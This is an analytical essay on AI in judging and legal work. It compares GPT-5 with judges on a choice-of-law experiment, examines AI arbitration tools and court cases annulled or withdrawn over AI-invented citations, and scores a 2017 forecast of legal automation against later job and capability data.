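The judges' 52 per cent understates how well they did, because 48 of the 61 received the South Dakota version, which they found harder. Posner and Saran's regression, which weights the eight versions equally, puts the judges at 61 per cent. Of the 13 judges who had a clear rule to apply, 10 followed it. The other 48 applied a standard and made 26 of the 29 departures from the law, so the size of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges depends on whether those 26 decisions were wrong.

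### Mistakes or discretion

Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer. It tells courts to weigh several connections, including the place of the injury, and the commentary lets them consider which state has the better law. One judge reasoned that the parties' shared home in Nebraska mattered little because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas. If that reading is legitimate, only three judges clearly broke the law, all of them among the 13 in the Wyoming version.

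The judges' written reasons mostly weaken this defence. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, so those judges misapplied the standard, which depends on where people lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. Even the opinion about the Kansas connections wrongly suggests that the driver lived in Nebraska because of his incarceration. According to the case file, he had lived there all his life.

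Another explanation is that some judges wanted to avoid the cap, which would have denied a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages. The law required 46 per cent of the judges to apply it, but only 31 per cent did. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so dislike of them is common among judges. Two Wyoming judges openly avoided the cap by invoking a "public policy exception". But only 19 of the 29 departures from the law avoided the cap, and the other 10 imposed it where the law did not, so dislike of caps explains at most two thirds of the departures.

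Habit may explain other departures from the law. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, were surprised that judges who had to apply South Dakota's modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule.

A judge may also give a poor legal reason for a result she wanted anyway. None of the 17 judges who wrongly avoided the cap in the South Dakota version mentioned it. Even so, if a judge hides her real reason behind a mistake about where people lived, the losing party can appeal only the mistake. About half of the departures under the standard are therefore errors by any measure, and the rest could be errors or discretion.

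### Law against fairness

The car accident experiment tested whether models follow the law, but not whether they can weigh it against fairness. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short invented cases. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

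People balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to apply the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but barely changed the models'. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, a larger effect than Posner and Saran achieved with GPT-4o.

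None of the three models was among the strongest by the end of 2026, so newer ones might balance better. The car-accident results don't support this, since only older models departed from the law to avoid the cap, and the two most advanced never did. But the models in that experiment were not asked to weigh fairness, and a model that follows the law in a case about which state's law applies could still weigh fairness when asked.

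Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is mostly an advantage, because the outcome of a case should not depend on which judge hears it, but it is a drawback when the legal question is unsettled. Suppose another customer offers $3 million for the bottling machine, so the seller could break its contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still come out ahead. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a seller should do this.

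In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems for advice on whether to break a contract. GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent, according to Vanderbilt Law School's article on the study. Telling the systems to act as attorneys moved some towards breach and others away from it. A court that replaced its judges with one model would become more consistent, but whoever chose the model would decide how the court treated breach in every later case.

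### Objections to models as interpreters

Some judges and lawyers have proposed using language models to interpret legal texts. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models already interpret contracts well enough to assist courts, and more cheaply than existing methods.

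In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that such methods have two gaps. The first is reliability, because small changes to a prompt can reverse the answer. They compare a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions. The second is whether the method measures the right thing. A perfectly run survey of what people think the sun's temperature is would not measure its actual temperature. Similarly, a model's prediction of the next words may not measure what a community of speakers means.

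There is good evidence for the first objection, at least for older models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked several models which side should win a set of invented disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions when asked again in identical words, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's judgments of criminal cases. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, and better prompts did not reliably remove it. The order of evidence also affects people, including judges.

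Posner and Saran tested the effect of wording by telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and that the researchers had chosen the facts deliberately. GPT-5 again followed the law every time. Because this was only one change of wording on one problem, it shows that a current model can be stable but does not show that models generally are.

The car-accident experiment also partly answers the second objection, from Grimmelman and colleagues, that supporters treat a persuasive opinion as proof of a principled process. A single opinion cannot prove that, but GPT-5's answers changed with the governing law and stayed the same when only the parties' characters changed. This is evidence that the law determined the result, whatever goes on inside the model. The evidence does not extend to questions such as the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", where nobody has fixed the correct answer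 in advance.

Pruss and Allen (2025, *Against AI Jurisprudence*) argue that models cannot make judging objective, because a judge who uses one still has to make discretionary choices and because what a legal term means depends partly on what it ought to mean. The disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 over breaking contracts supports them, since choosing between the two models would be a legal choice. Pruss and Allen also argue that meaning gathered from the public's writing has no democratic legitimacy. Better models would not answer that objection, because it concerns who may decide. It has less force where both sides have agreed in advance to let an AI decide, as parties to an arbitration can.

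*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even a model that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations between patterns in texts. If a litigant is entitled to a decision made for legal reasons, an accurate prediction is not enough. Human judges may not meet this requirement either. Posner believes that published opinions often omit the real reasons for a decision, and the judges who avoided the Kansas cap without mentioning it may be an example. But a judge who hides her reasons is failing to do what the law expects of her, so this shows only that the requirement is hard to enforce.

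### Whether following doctrine is judgment

The 48 judges in the South Dakota version split 22 to 26, but this is weak evidence that the question was one of judgment, on which competent people can disagree. Klerman and Spamann had designed the case to have one answer, and at least 14 of the judges disagreed because of a mistake. GPT-5 may have come closer to applying a rule that it had correctly extracted from the cited cases than to exercising judgment. That is still a substantial legal skill, which the judges often failed to show. It is also more than the software behind Robodebt could do, because nobody had written the rule down for GPT-5.

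A better test would change the facts gradually, first shortening the time the two friends had lived in Nebraska from a lifetime to a month, then adding connections to Kansas one at a time. A decision-maker with judgment, unlike one that always chose the parties' home state, should change its answer at some point and give reasons that other lawyers find defensible. Nobody appears to have run this test on judges or models.

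Another way to handle questions without a right answer is to ask experts which answer is better. In the Stanford study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), professors usually preferred the AI answers to their colleagues'. According to Boing Boing's report on the study, the professors marked 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, against 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers. The result makes it harder to argue that models do well only when the law is mechanical. However, the questions were ones students might ask about contract law, and answering a student well does not require deciding which side should win a case.

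Reasonableness is the most common standard in law. Researchers at Duke University compared chatbots' and people's views of what a reasonable person would do. Duke Today (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

The car-accident experiment poses another problem for the retrieval-first claim, because people had already found the facts and the relevant cases and GPT-5 only had to decide. Finding the right cases may be harder for a model than applying them. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 true-or-false questions based on Korean court decisions, tested 13 models on tasks that support a judge's work. Many of them did badly at picking out the relevant precedents from a list and at noticing that a summary had left out something legally important. The models and questions differ from those in the American experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive.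 But these results give little support to the forecast that models will master precedent searches well before they can apply precedents.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested what happens when working judges are given a model as an assistant, whereas the experiments with invented cases put a model in the judge's place. They worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, which searches the country's statutes and case law before it answers. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts, about half the country's trial judges, into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

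Trained judges used the tool about four times as much as those who had it without specific training. A district with the median share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, an increase of 6.3 per cent over the average. The researchers estimate that the tool saved at least $10 for every dollar spent, counting what the same output would otherwise have cost in judges' salaries.

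The researchers randomised judges, but the court records count cases by district. The 6.3 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing districts that happened to have more trained judges with districts that had fewer, which is weaker evidence than a count of each judge's own cases. The rate of appeals fell slightly, which gives no sign that faster decisions were worse. But appeals are a rough measure of quality, since someone who wrongly loses a case may lack the money to appeal. Without an answer key like the one Klerman and Spamann used, the trial cannot show whether the judges decided more cases correctly.

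Judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with writing. The training led them to use it more to improve and summarise text and less to answer open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer takes longer to catch. This shift from finding the law towards drafting is the reverse of what the retrieval-first claim would suggest, although the researchers had encouraged it. Judges with access to JudgeGPT later issued opinions containing more text that a classifier attributed to AI. The trial did not measure how closely they had read that text before signing the opinions.

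## Arbitrators and courts that use AI to draft decisions

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, has formalized what JudgeGPT's users in Pakistan did informally. Its AI Arbitrator, launched on 3 November 2025, drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and signs. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the arbitrator decides the case herself and uses the software as a drafting aid, or signs whatever it produces, which would mean a machine is making binding decisions.

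### How the AI Arbitrator works

Suppose a subcontractor claims $18,000 from a builder for extra concrete work. Under the contract, the builder has to pay for extras only if it ordered them in writing, and it gave no written order for this work. The subcontractor argues that the builder gave up this requirement by paying for three earlier extras without written orders. Two good arbitrators could disagree about whether three payments are enough, so even this small case calls for judgment.

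At launch the tool accepted only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, and the National Law Review reports a limit of $25,000 per claim. Both parties must agree to use it, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. The association trained the tool on about 1,400 of its past documents-only construction cases, according to Law360 (2025), and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

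The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the process:

1. Each side submits a position statement, its evidence and its legal authorities.
2. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. It writes an overview of the case with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment for the human arbitrator's benefit.
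4. It summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who edits the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and she gives feedback on the analysis.
5. It drafts an award, which she revises, signs and issues.

The parties' check protects them against a misread file. If the software overlooked the three earlier payments, the subcontractor could point this out at the second step. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the conclusion that three payments were enough came from the arbitrator or the software.

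Shortly before the launch, the American Arbitration Association (2025) described the tool as not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. Limiting it to small claims without witnesses removes questions about who is lying, but small claims can still raise difficult legal questions.

### Projected savings and the missing case count

The association expected the tool to make cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and about 35 per cent cheaper. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

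By early December 2026 the association was describing figures nearly identical to the original projection as "early results" from construction disputes, without giving the number of cases or saying what it had compared them with. Until it does, the figures are best treated as a projection. Even a real difference in speed could mislead, because parties who can agree on an unfamiliar procedure probably have a simpler or friendlier dispute than most.

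The association has since extended the tool to commercial disputes, still only for two-party cases decided on documents alone. It has not published how many cases of either kind the tool has handled. It also sells the Resolution Simulator (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which applies the same analysis to one party's submissions and returns a non-binding decision. The same software can therefore predict for a subcontractor how an arbitrator might rule and, in another case, draft the ruling.

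There is no public evidence that the tool is good at deciding cases. The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), mentions testing its accuracy but gives no results. A natural test would be to withhold some past awards from training and compare the tool's decisions with them, though human arbitrators given the same files would also disagree with some of those awards. In *The AI Arbitrator*, a post on the association's website, a supporter of the project writes that they do not know whether AI can yet decide any kind of arbitration, and that the only way to find out is to try. The association has therefore offered the procedure to the public before outsiders could check whether the software had reached the capability threshold.

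The same post presents arbitration as a step towards using AI in the courts. The association's chief executive, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, is moving to the AI company Clio to run its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

### The Quebec award

Parties who use the AI Arbitrator know that software will draft the award, but the losing party in a Quebec arbitration discovered the use of AI through the award's footnotes. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the dispute, a claim for C$1.225 million in pay from a health authority. The authority argued that the claim had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed and dismissed the claim in August 2025. His reasons relied on an academic article, three court decisions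 and an arbitral award, none of which existed.

On 22 April 2026 Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, in what Mayer Brown calls the first publicly reported ruling of its kind. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He treated the invented sources as evidence of this, since they were the only authorities supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning. Excerpts on Barry Sookman's blog (2026) show that Sheehan reached this conclusion on the balance of probabilities, without expert evidence. Legal errors alone would not have justified annulment, because an arbitrator's legal errors are not a ground for it in Quebec.

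Jeanniot gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the software supplied justification for a decision he had already made. The false citations fit either account, so they are much better evidence that he didn't check his reasons than that he let the software decide. Even if he made the decision himself, the unchecked reasons did harm because, as Sheehan pointed out, a party could reasonably believe that reading real decisions would have made him reconsider.

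In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted an explanation like Jeanniot's. A judge had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from medical fees and included its answers in his ruling. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had consulted the tool only after reaching and justifying his decision.

Sheehan did not hold that every AI-drafted award is invalid, and a court might uphold one if the arbitrator made little use of AI or used it only on a minor point. Mayer Brown explains that a losing party has a harder task under English law, because the party must show that the arbitrators might well have decided differently without the irregularity. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

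### FJL v TGO

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a family case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and later ordered that the children stay at their school while the father appealed. Lawyers for both sides agreed that this later judgment contained 11 faulty citations or quotations. Some gave the right case name with the wrong reference, or attributed a passage from one case to another. The acting judge also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in several paragraphs.

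On 31 July 2026 all three appeal judges upheld the order. Two held that it was correct on the facts and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding because the acting judge had not been heard. Her statement that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent" is therefore her own opinion, not the court's ruling. She added that if she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to a fair hearing. Instead she reconsidered the order using real cases and reached the same result.

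India's Supreme Court took a much stricter view in a ruling of 2 July 2026, which Opperman quotes, holding that a decision relying on any invented precedent is no decision at all, even if the precedent made no difference to the outcome. Under that rule, the South African order would have been invalid, although every judge who considered it on appeal thought it was correct.

The Indian rule avoids the need to work out who really decided the case and encourages judges to check their sources. But it can cancel a sound decision over one bad citation, and it lets a judgment written entirely by a machine stand if all its citations are real. The South African majority could decide more easily than Sheehan because it could examine the order itself, whereas he had to ask how the arbitrator had reached the award.

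### Two withdrawn American orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with generative AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the orders, including misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who were not in the case.

In New Jersey, Judge Neals (2025) told the courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on an opinion in a securities lawsuit, against his chambers' rules. Defence lawyers reported mistakes in the opinion on 22 July, about three weeks after the court published it. By then, shareholders in a related case had already cited it as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law (2025).

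Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The judge replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Wingate and another judge stated that their chambers had issued early drafts by mistake, without the usual several rounds of review.

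These cases show that a court can issue a binding ruling before anyone has properly checked the text, and that the opposing lawyers may be the ones who notice the errors. They don't show that either judge let AI decide. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. As with lawyers' briefs, this should catch invented cases but not errors that are harder to detect.

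### What courts let judges do with AI

The U.S. federal courts' interim guidance of 31 July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions to AI, including deciding cases. It also recommends that they verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). These recommendations are meant to leave room for experiments until the courts adopt permanent rules.

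English guidance holds judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and warns them not to put confidential information into public chatbots. It leaves room for uses like that of Lord Justice Birss, an appeal judge who said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and found it "jolly useful". The Canadian Judicial Council uses stricter wording and bars judges from delegating decisions to any computer program, however capable. South Africa had no guidelines when Opperman wrote, though its judges had resolved to adopt a policy.

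The European Union's AI Act does not ban AI from courtrooms, but it classes as high-risk any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It treats similar systems in arbitration the same way when the result has legal effects for the parties. Providers and users of high-risk systems must meet extra requirements, including human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. The statement that final decisions must remain human appears only in the Act's explanatory recitals, which are not binding.

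China's courts use AI heavily under a similar rule. The Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI may not replace judges and that judges should treat its output only as a reference. In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a system, based on a large language model, that helps with cases from filing to drafting judgments. As in Pakistan, a judge still issues the decision.

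Estonia never had a robot judge. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country was designing one to decide claims of under €7,000, and the story still circulates. Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that there had been no such project. The ministry was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, which is much closer to what the German tax office does than to a machine weighing the two sides of a case.

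None of these countries openly lets a language model issue a court judgment without a human. This is evidence about the authority threshold but only weak evidence about reliance, because official rules describe what judges may do, which can differ from how they work. Opperman searched for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had delegated the outcome of a case to AI, and found none. But a judge who had done so would be unlikely to admit it, and others might not notice if the citations were real.

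### What a signature adds

A human signature lets courts enforce an award in the ordinary way and gives the losing party someone to hold responsible. Sheehan could order the parties to choose a new arbitrator, and Opperman's judgment went to the body that regulates lawyers. Neither effect depends on how carefully the signer read the draft. A signature improves the decision only if the signer would notice and correct a mistake.

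Courts heard challenges to decisions drafted by human assistants before AI. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls that in 1999, as a trainee lawyer in South Africa, he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing party found out from the arbitrator's detailed fee record and tried to overturn the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused, because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It held that what mattered was whether the arbitrator had used his own judgment.

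The AI Arbitrator easily passes the consent part of this test, but it is less certain to pass the judgment part. Milo worked from the arbitrator's own views on the dispute, whereas the AI Arbitrator analyses the issues first and the human responds. An arbitrator who has just read a fluent argument that the builder gave up its right to written orders may find it harder to think of the opposing argument. The Redgrave expert's changed codings may be an example of such persuasion. The association could reduce this risk by having arbitrators record a provisional answer on each issue before they see the analysis.

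The American Arbitration Association's supporter expects arbitrators to be especially careful because they know they are part of an experiment. That is plausible for the first few cases, but less so for the two-hundredth. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey the Association ran with the research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. Regular users may have learned that it is reliable, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it. The same result would also appear if regular users had stopped checking its work.

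How often arbitrators change a draft does not by itself show how much the draft influenced them. If they sign 200 awards and reverse the software's proposed outcome in four, the drafts may have been excellent, or the arbitrators may not have read them closely. To find out, other arbitrators could decide the same 200 files without seeing any draft. If they disagreed with the software in 40 cases, including the four reversals, the draft probably influenced the signing arbitrators in most of the other 36. That would not show that the influence was bad, because the software might have been right.

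Planting mistakes in drafts would test arbitrators' attention more clearly. Researchers could insert a wrong date or a misread clause into the drafts for closed cases and count how many arbitrators catch it. This would not measure how well arbitrators judge contested points, such as whether three payments are enough, because those points have no agreed answer. But an arbitrator who misses a wrong date is unlikely to be weighing the harder questions carefully.

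The association will need many cases before such figures mean much. If arbitrators signed 20 awards without reversing any, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Law360 suggests tracking the time and cost of cases, the quality of awards and the number of challenges. Challenges are a poor measure, because parties can object only on narrow grounds and never see the draft. Time records would be more useful, since an arbitrator who bills 20 minutes for a file that takes two hours to read has not read it. However, some of the promised cost saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending less time on each case, so the association has a reason to welcome short times even when they suggest that arbitrators are not reading the files.

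Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. Invented cases should be rarer with the AI Arbitrator because it works from authorities that the parties have supplied and had a chance to check. The best remaining evidence of excessive reliance is how the signed award differs from the AI's draft. Without identifying any party, the association could publish how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome, amount or main reasons.

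## A 2017 forecast of legal automation, checked against the record

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy made a forecast specific enough to score, unlike most predictions about machines and lawyers. They rated thirteen kinds of legal work, attached a percentage to each rating and gave a period of "roughly the next decade", which ends in 2027. Levy was one of the economists who defined routine tasks in 2003. The forecast applies the same idea to lawyers, but it also counts rules that software estimates from data.

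### Invoices from large law firms

Sky Analytics, a company that checks legal bills for corporate clients, gave Remus and Levy anonymised invoices from 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices totalled $2.31 billion. Remus and Levy used the lawyers' task codes to calculate each category's share of the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

The invoices leave out solo practitioners, who make up about 40 per cent of US lawyers, and the contract lawyers firms hire by the project to review documents. Lawyers also choose their own billing codes. Legal research made up only 0.5 per cent of hours, but one interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for it, so lawyers may record the time under "legal analysis and strategy" or leave it out.

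After eighteen months of interviews with computer scientists, software developers and lawyers, Remus and Levy rated software's effect on lawyers' hours in each category of legal work as strong, moderate or light. They also ranked the categories by how hard they would be to automate, and the two orders differ. Document management (filing and databases) ranked easiest to automate, but they rated the effect light because clerks did most of that work and the software had existed for years. They ranked legal writing as easier to automate than legal research but expected software to save less time on writing. That ranking is hard to reconcile with their description of legal writing as very difficult to automate.

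### How they reached 13 per cent

The percentages came mostly from other industries. For a strong effect, Remus and Levy assumed that software would replace 85 per cent of the hours, a deliberately high figure. Their 19 per cent for a moderate effect came from a bank that had switched from paper cheques to digital images when handling problems such as cheques on closed accounts. The bank then needed 470 employees for the same work instead of 650, a fall of 28 per cent. Remus and Levy attributed two thirds of that fall to the images and the rest to a reorganisation. The 5 per cent for a light effect came from a study of 42 medical practices that adopted electronic records.

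| Rating | Categories | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, document drafting, case administration, due diligence, legal research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, client advice, fact investigation, other communications, negotiation, document management | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |
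| Total | | 99.8% | | 13.8% |

Remus and Levy give the total as 13 per cent, probably because they used hours from 2014 alone. They expected firms to take about five years to adopt the software, so the loss would be about 2.5 per cent a year. They assumed that the amount of legal work would stay the same.

Legal analysis and strategy is the largest part of the forecast total. It took up 28.5 per cent of hours, so a 19 per cent saving there adds 5.4 percentage points, against 3.5 for document review. The 19 per cent is a guess, taken from a bank's cheque department, about how much time software would save lawyers on this work.

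### Junior lawyers and partners

A large firm gives each task to the cheapest lawyer who can do it acceptably, so how it assigns work shows which tasks people find hard. The common belief that machines take junior work first is only partly right. It fits document review, which filled 8.5 per cent of the hours of associates in their first two years and 1.1 per cent of partners' hours. But the same associates spent 13.9 per cent of their time investigating facts, twice the partners' share, and software could do little of that work because it involves questioning people.

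Applying the three percentages to each group's hours gives a saving of about 17 per cent for the newest associates, 14 per cent for other associates and 12 per cent for partners. Remus and Levy explain that the gap is small because lawyers at every level spend much of their time in unscripted conversation. This gives forecasters reason to be wary of using the career ladder as a guide, since a task that firms give to beginners can still be hard for a machine.

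### Scoring the thirteen ratings

In the table below, a rating is right if, by late 2026, software could do about as much of the task as the rating implied, wrong if controlled tests show that software could do clearly more or less, and undecided if no good test covers the core of the task. The authority threshold doesn't apply, because a lawyer's brief or advice binds nobody. The thirteen categories come from lawyers' invoices, so they leave out deciding cases, and the forecast can't be used to test the last step of the retrieval-first claim.

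| Task | Rating | Capability | Reliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Strong | Matched reviewers in 2009 | Some parties hand over documents that nobody has read | Right |
| Due diligence | Moderate | Finds and sorts clauses, but no full test of spotting the unexpected | Lawyers check the findings | Right so far |
| Document drafting | Moderate | Matched lawyers on first drafts in 2025 | Lawyers revise the drafts | Wrong, too low |
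| Legal research | Moderate | Outscored lawyers in October 2025 | Common, sometimes without checks | Wrong, too low |
| Legal analysis and strategy | Moderate | Strong at applying precedent, weak at judging a client's risks | Unclear | Undecided |
| Case administration | Moderate | No known test | Unclear | Undecided |
| Legal writing | Light | Large savings of time in trials | Some lawyers file text they have not checked | Wrong, too low |
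| Negotiation | Light | Concedes too much in contract tests | Lawyers sign off | Right so far |
| Advising clients | Light | Good answers to students' questions, no known test with clients | Unclear | Undecided |
| Fact investigation | Light | Matches lawyers on chronologies, no known test on interviews | Unclear | Undecided |
| Court appearances, other communications, document management | Light | No known test | Unclear | Undecided |

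Remus and Levy were right about document review software but too optimistic about how quickly lawyers would adopt it. Most lawyers in the American Bar Association's 2022 survey had never come across predictive coding.

Three ratings were right, three were wrong and seven are undecided. Those seven cover 74 per cent of the hours, so nobody can yet confirm or reject the 13 per cent figure. All three errors were underestimates. With so few, that could be chance, but there is an obvious common cause, since all three involve finding or writing text.

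### Legal writing

Remus and Levy defined legal writing as work that sets out the law or applies it to particular facts, such as a memo or a brief. It took up 11.4 per cent of hours at the largest firms and 17.7 per cent at the others. If they had rated the effect of automation on legal writing as strong, the total saving at the largest firms would have been 23 per cent instead of 13.8.

McGinnis and Pearce had cited automated reports of baseball games as a sign that machines would soon write briefs. Remus and Levy, explaining their light rating, replied that a baseball game has a fixed structure and a final score, so software only has to choose prewritten phrases and insert the players' names. A brief has no such structure. A lawyer has to work out the facts and the law together, because each affects which parts of the other are relevant. She can use the same case to support either side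 and sometimes has to borrow a concept from another area of law. Remus and Levy thought it "currently impossible" to model the use of precedent for a computer.

All of this was true of the software they examined, but they wrongly expected the next decade's software to work in much the same way. Language models learned to write without templates or anyone modelling how lawyers use precedent. In the Minnesota trial of 2023, GPT-4 saved students about 12 per cent of their time on a client memo, more than twice the 5 per cent forecast. A year later, newer tools saved between 12 and 37 per cent of the time spent on five of six tasks, though not all of those were legal writing.

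Remus and Levy called their analysis "admittedly linear" and argued that anyone who predicts radical innovation has some responsibility to explain why. That is fair, but a forecaster who expects methods to stay the same for ten years should also explain why.

The light rating could still turn out to be right about hours. The trials used students, and checking every citation may take up much of the time a practising lawyer saves. Updated invoice data would settle the question. But even if the rating is right about hours, the reason given for it, that computers couldn't do much of the work, was wrong.

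### Paralegals at 94 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had scored whole occupations four years earlier. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as open to automation or not, and described each by nine features, such as originality, persuasion and negotiation. They trained a classifier on the labels and used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Paralegals scored 94 per cent and lawyers 3.5 per cent. They gave only a vague timescale, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

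Paralegals and lawyers were both among the 70 occupations labelled by hand, so their scores partly repeat the researchers' opinions. The nine features did little to distinguish judges from the law clerks who assist them. Frey and Osborne had labelled judges as safe from automation and clerks as open to it, but the classifier gave judges 40 per cent and clerks 41 per cent. Administrative law judges, who hear disputes with government agencies, scored 64 per cent, and arbitrators, whom the official classification groups with mediators, scored 6 per cent.

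Frey and Osborne's contrast between paralegals and lawyers has held up poorly. They expected computerised research to replace paralegals and help lawyers, whose own work would not be automated until machines had more creativity and social skill. A language model that does a paralegal's research can also write a lawyer's memo. However, the scores were meant to measure full automation, which neither occupation has undergone, and the forecast runs until 2033.

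### What happened to the jobs

The number of US lawyers has grown since Markoff's 2011 article about armies of expensive lawyers. The American Bar Association counted 1,245,205 active lawyers in its 2012 statistics (ABA Journal, *Lawyer population is up 6.6% in 10 years*, 2022). The total was 1,338,678 at the end of 2017, the year of the forecast (ABA Journal, *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*). It reached 1.37 million in 2025 (ABA Journal, *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020*, 2025). State bars supply the numbers and sometimes change how they count, so small changes mean little.

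Counts of paralegals disagree, but none shows a collapse:

- Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants* has 379,236 in 2014 and 471,684 in 2024, a rise of 24 per cent over the decade.
- FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, counts only full-time employees. It has 361,000 in 2021, 388,000 in 2022 and 378,000 in 2025.
- A survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics had 354,890 in the edition current in September 2024. The figure for May 2025 was 392,880, according to Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*.

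The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* projects a flatter outlook for paralegals, with almost no change in employment between 2024 and 2034, and cites AI as one reason.

Legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, some 20,800 more than a year earlier, according to Mehta's *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (2026). Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that the total reached a record that month. This growth did not come from a general hiring boom, since US employers added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

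The law graduates of 2024 also had the highest employment rate in nearly four decades, and their class was 12 per cent larger than any since 2012, according to 2Civility's *US Lawyer Population Grows for First Time Since 2020*. But many firms choose their recruits well before graduation, so this employment rate is weak evidence of the effect of the tools available in 2026.

Contract lawyers who review documents had the most to lose from predictive coding and are the hardest group to count. People in the industry told Remus and Levy that software had replaced these lawyers in parts of discovery, but that the growing volume of documents had kept their numbers up. That was before generative AI, which took a small fraction of the hours the human team did in the Redgrave study. Software has also affected these lawyers' legal status. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted a contract lawyer's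 argument that the document sorting he described was not the practice of law, because a machine could have done it. He was claiming overtime pay, which US law denies to people doing professional work.

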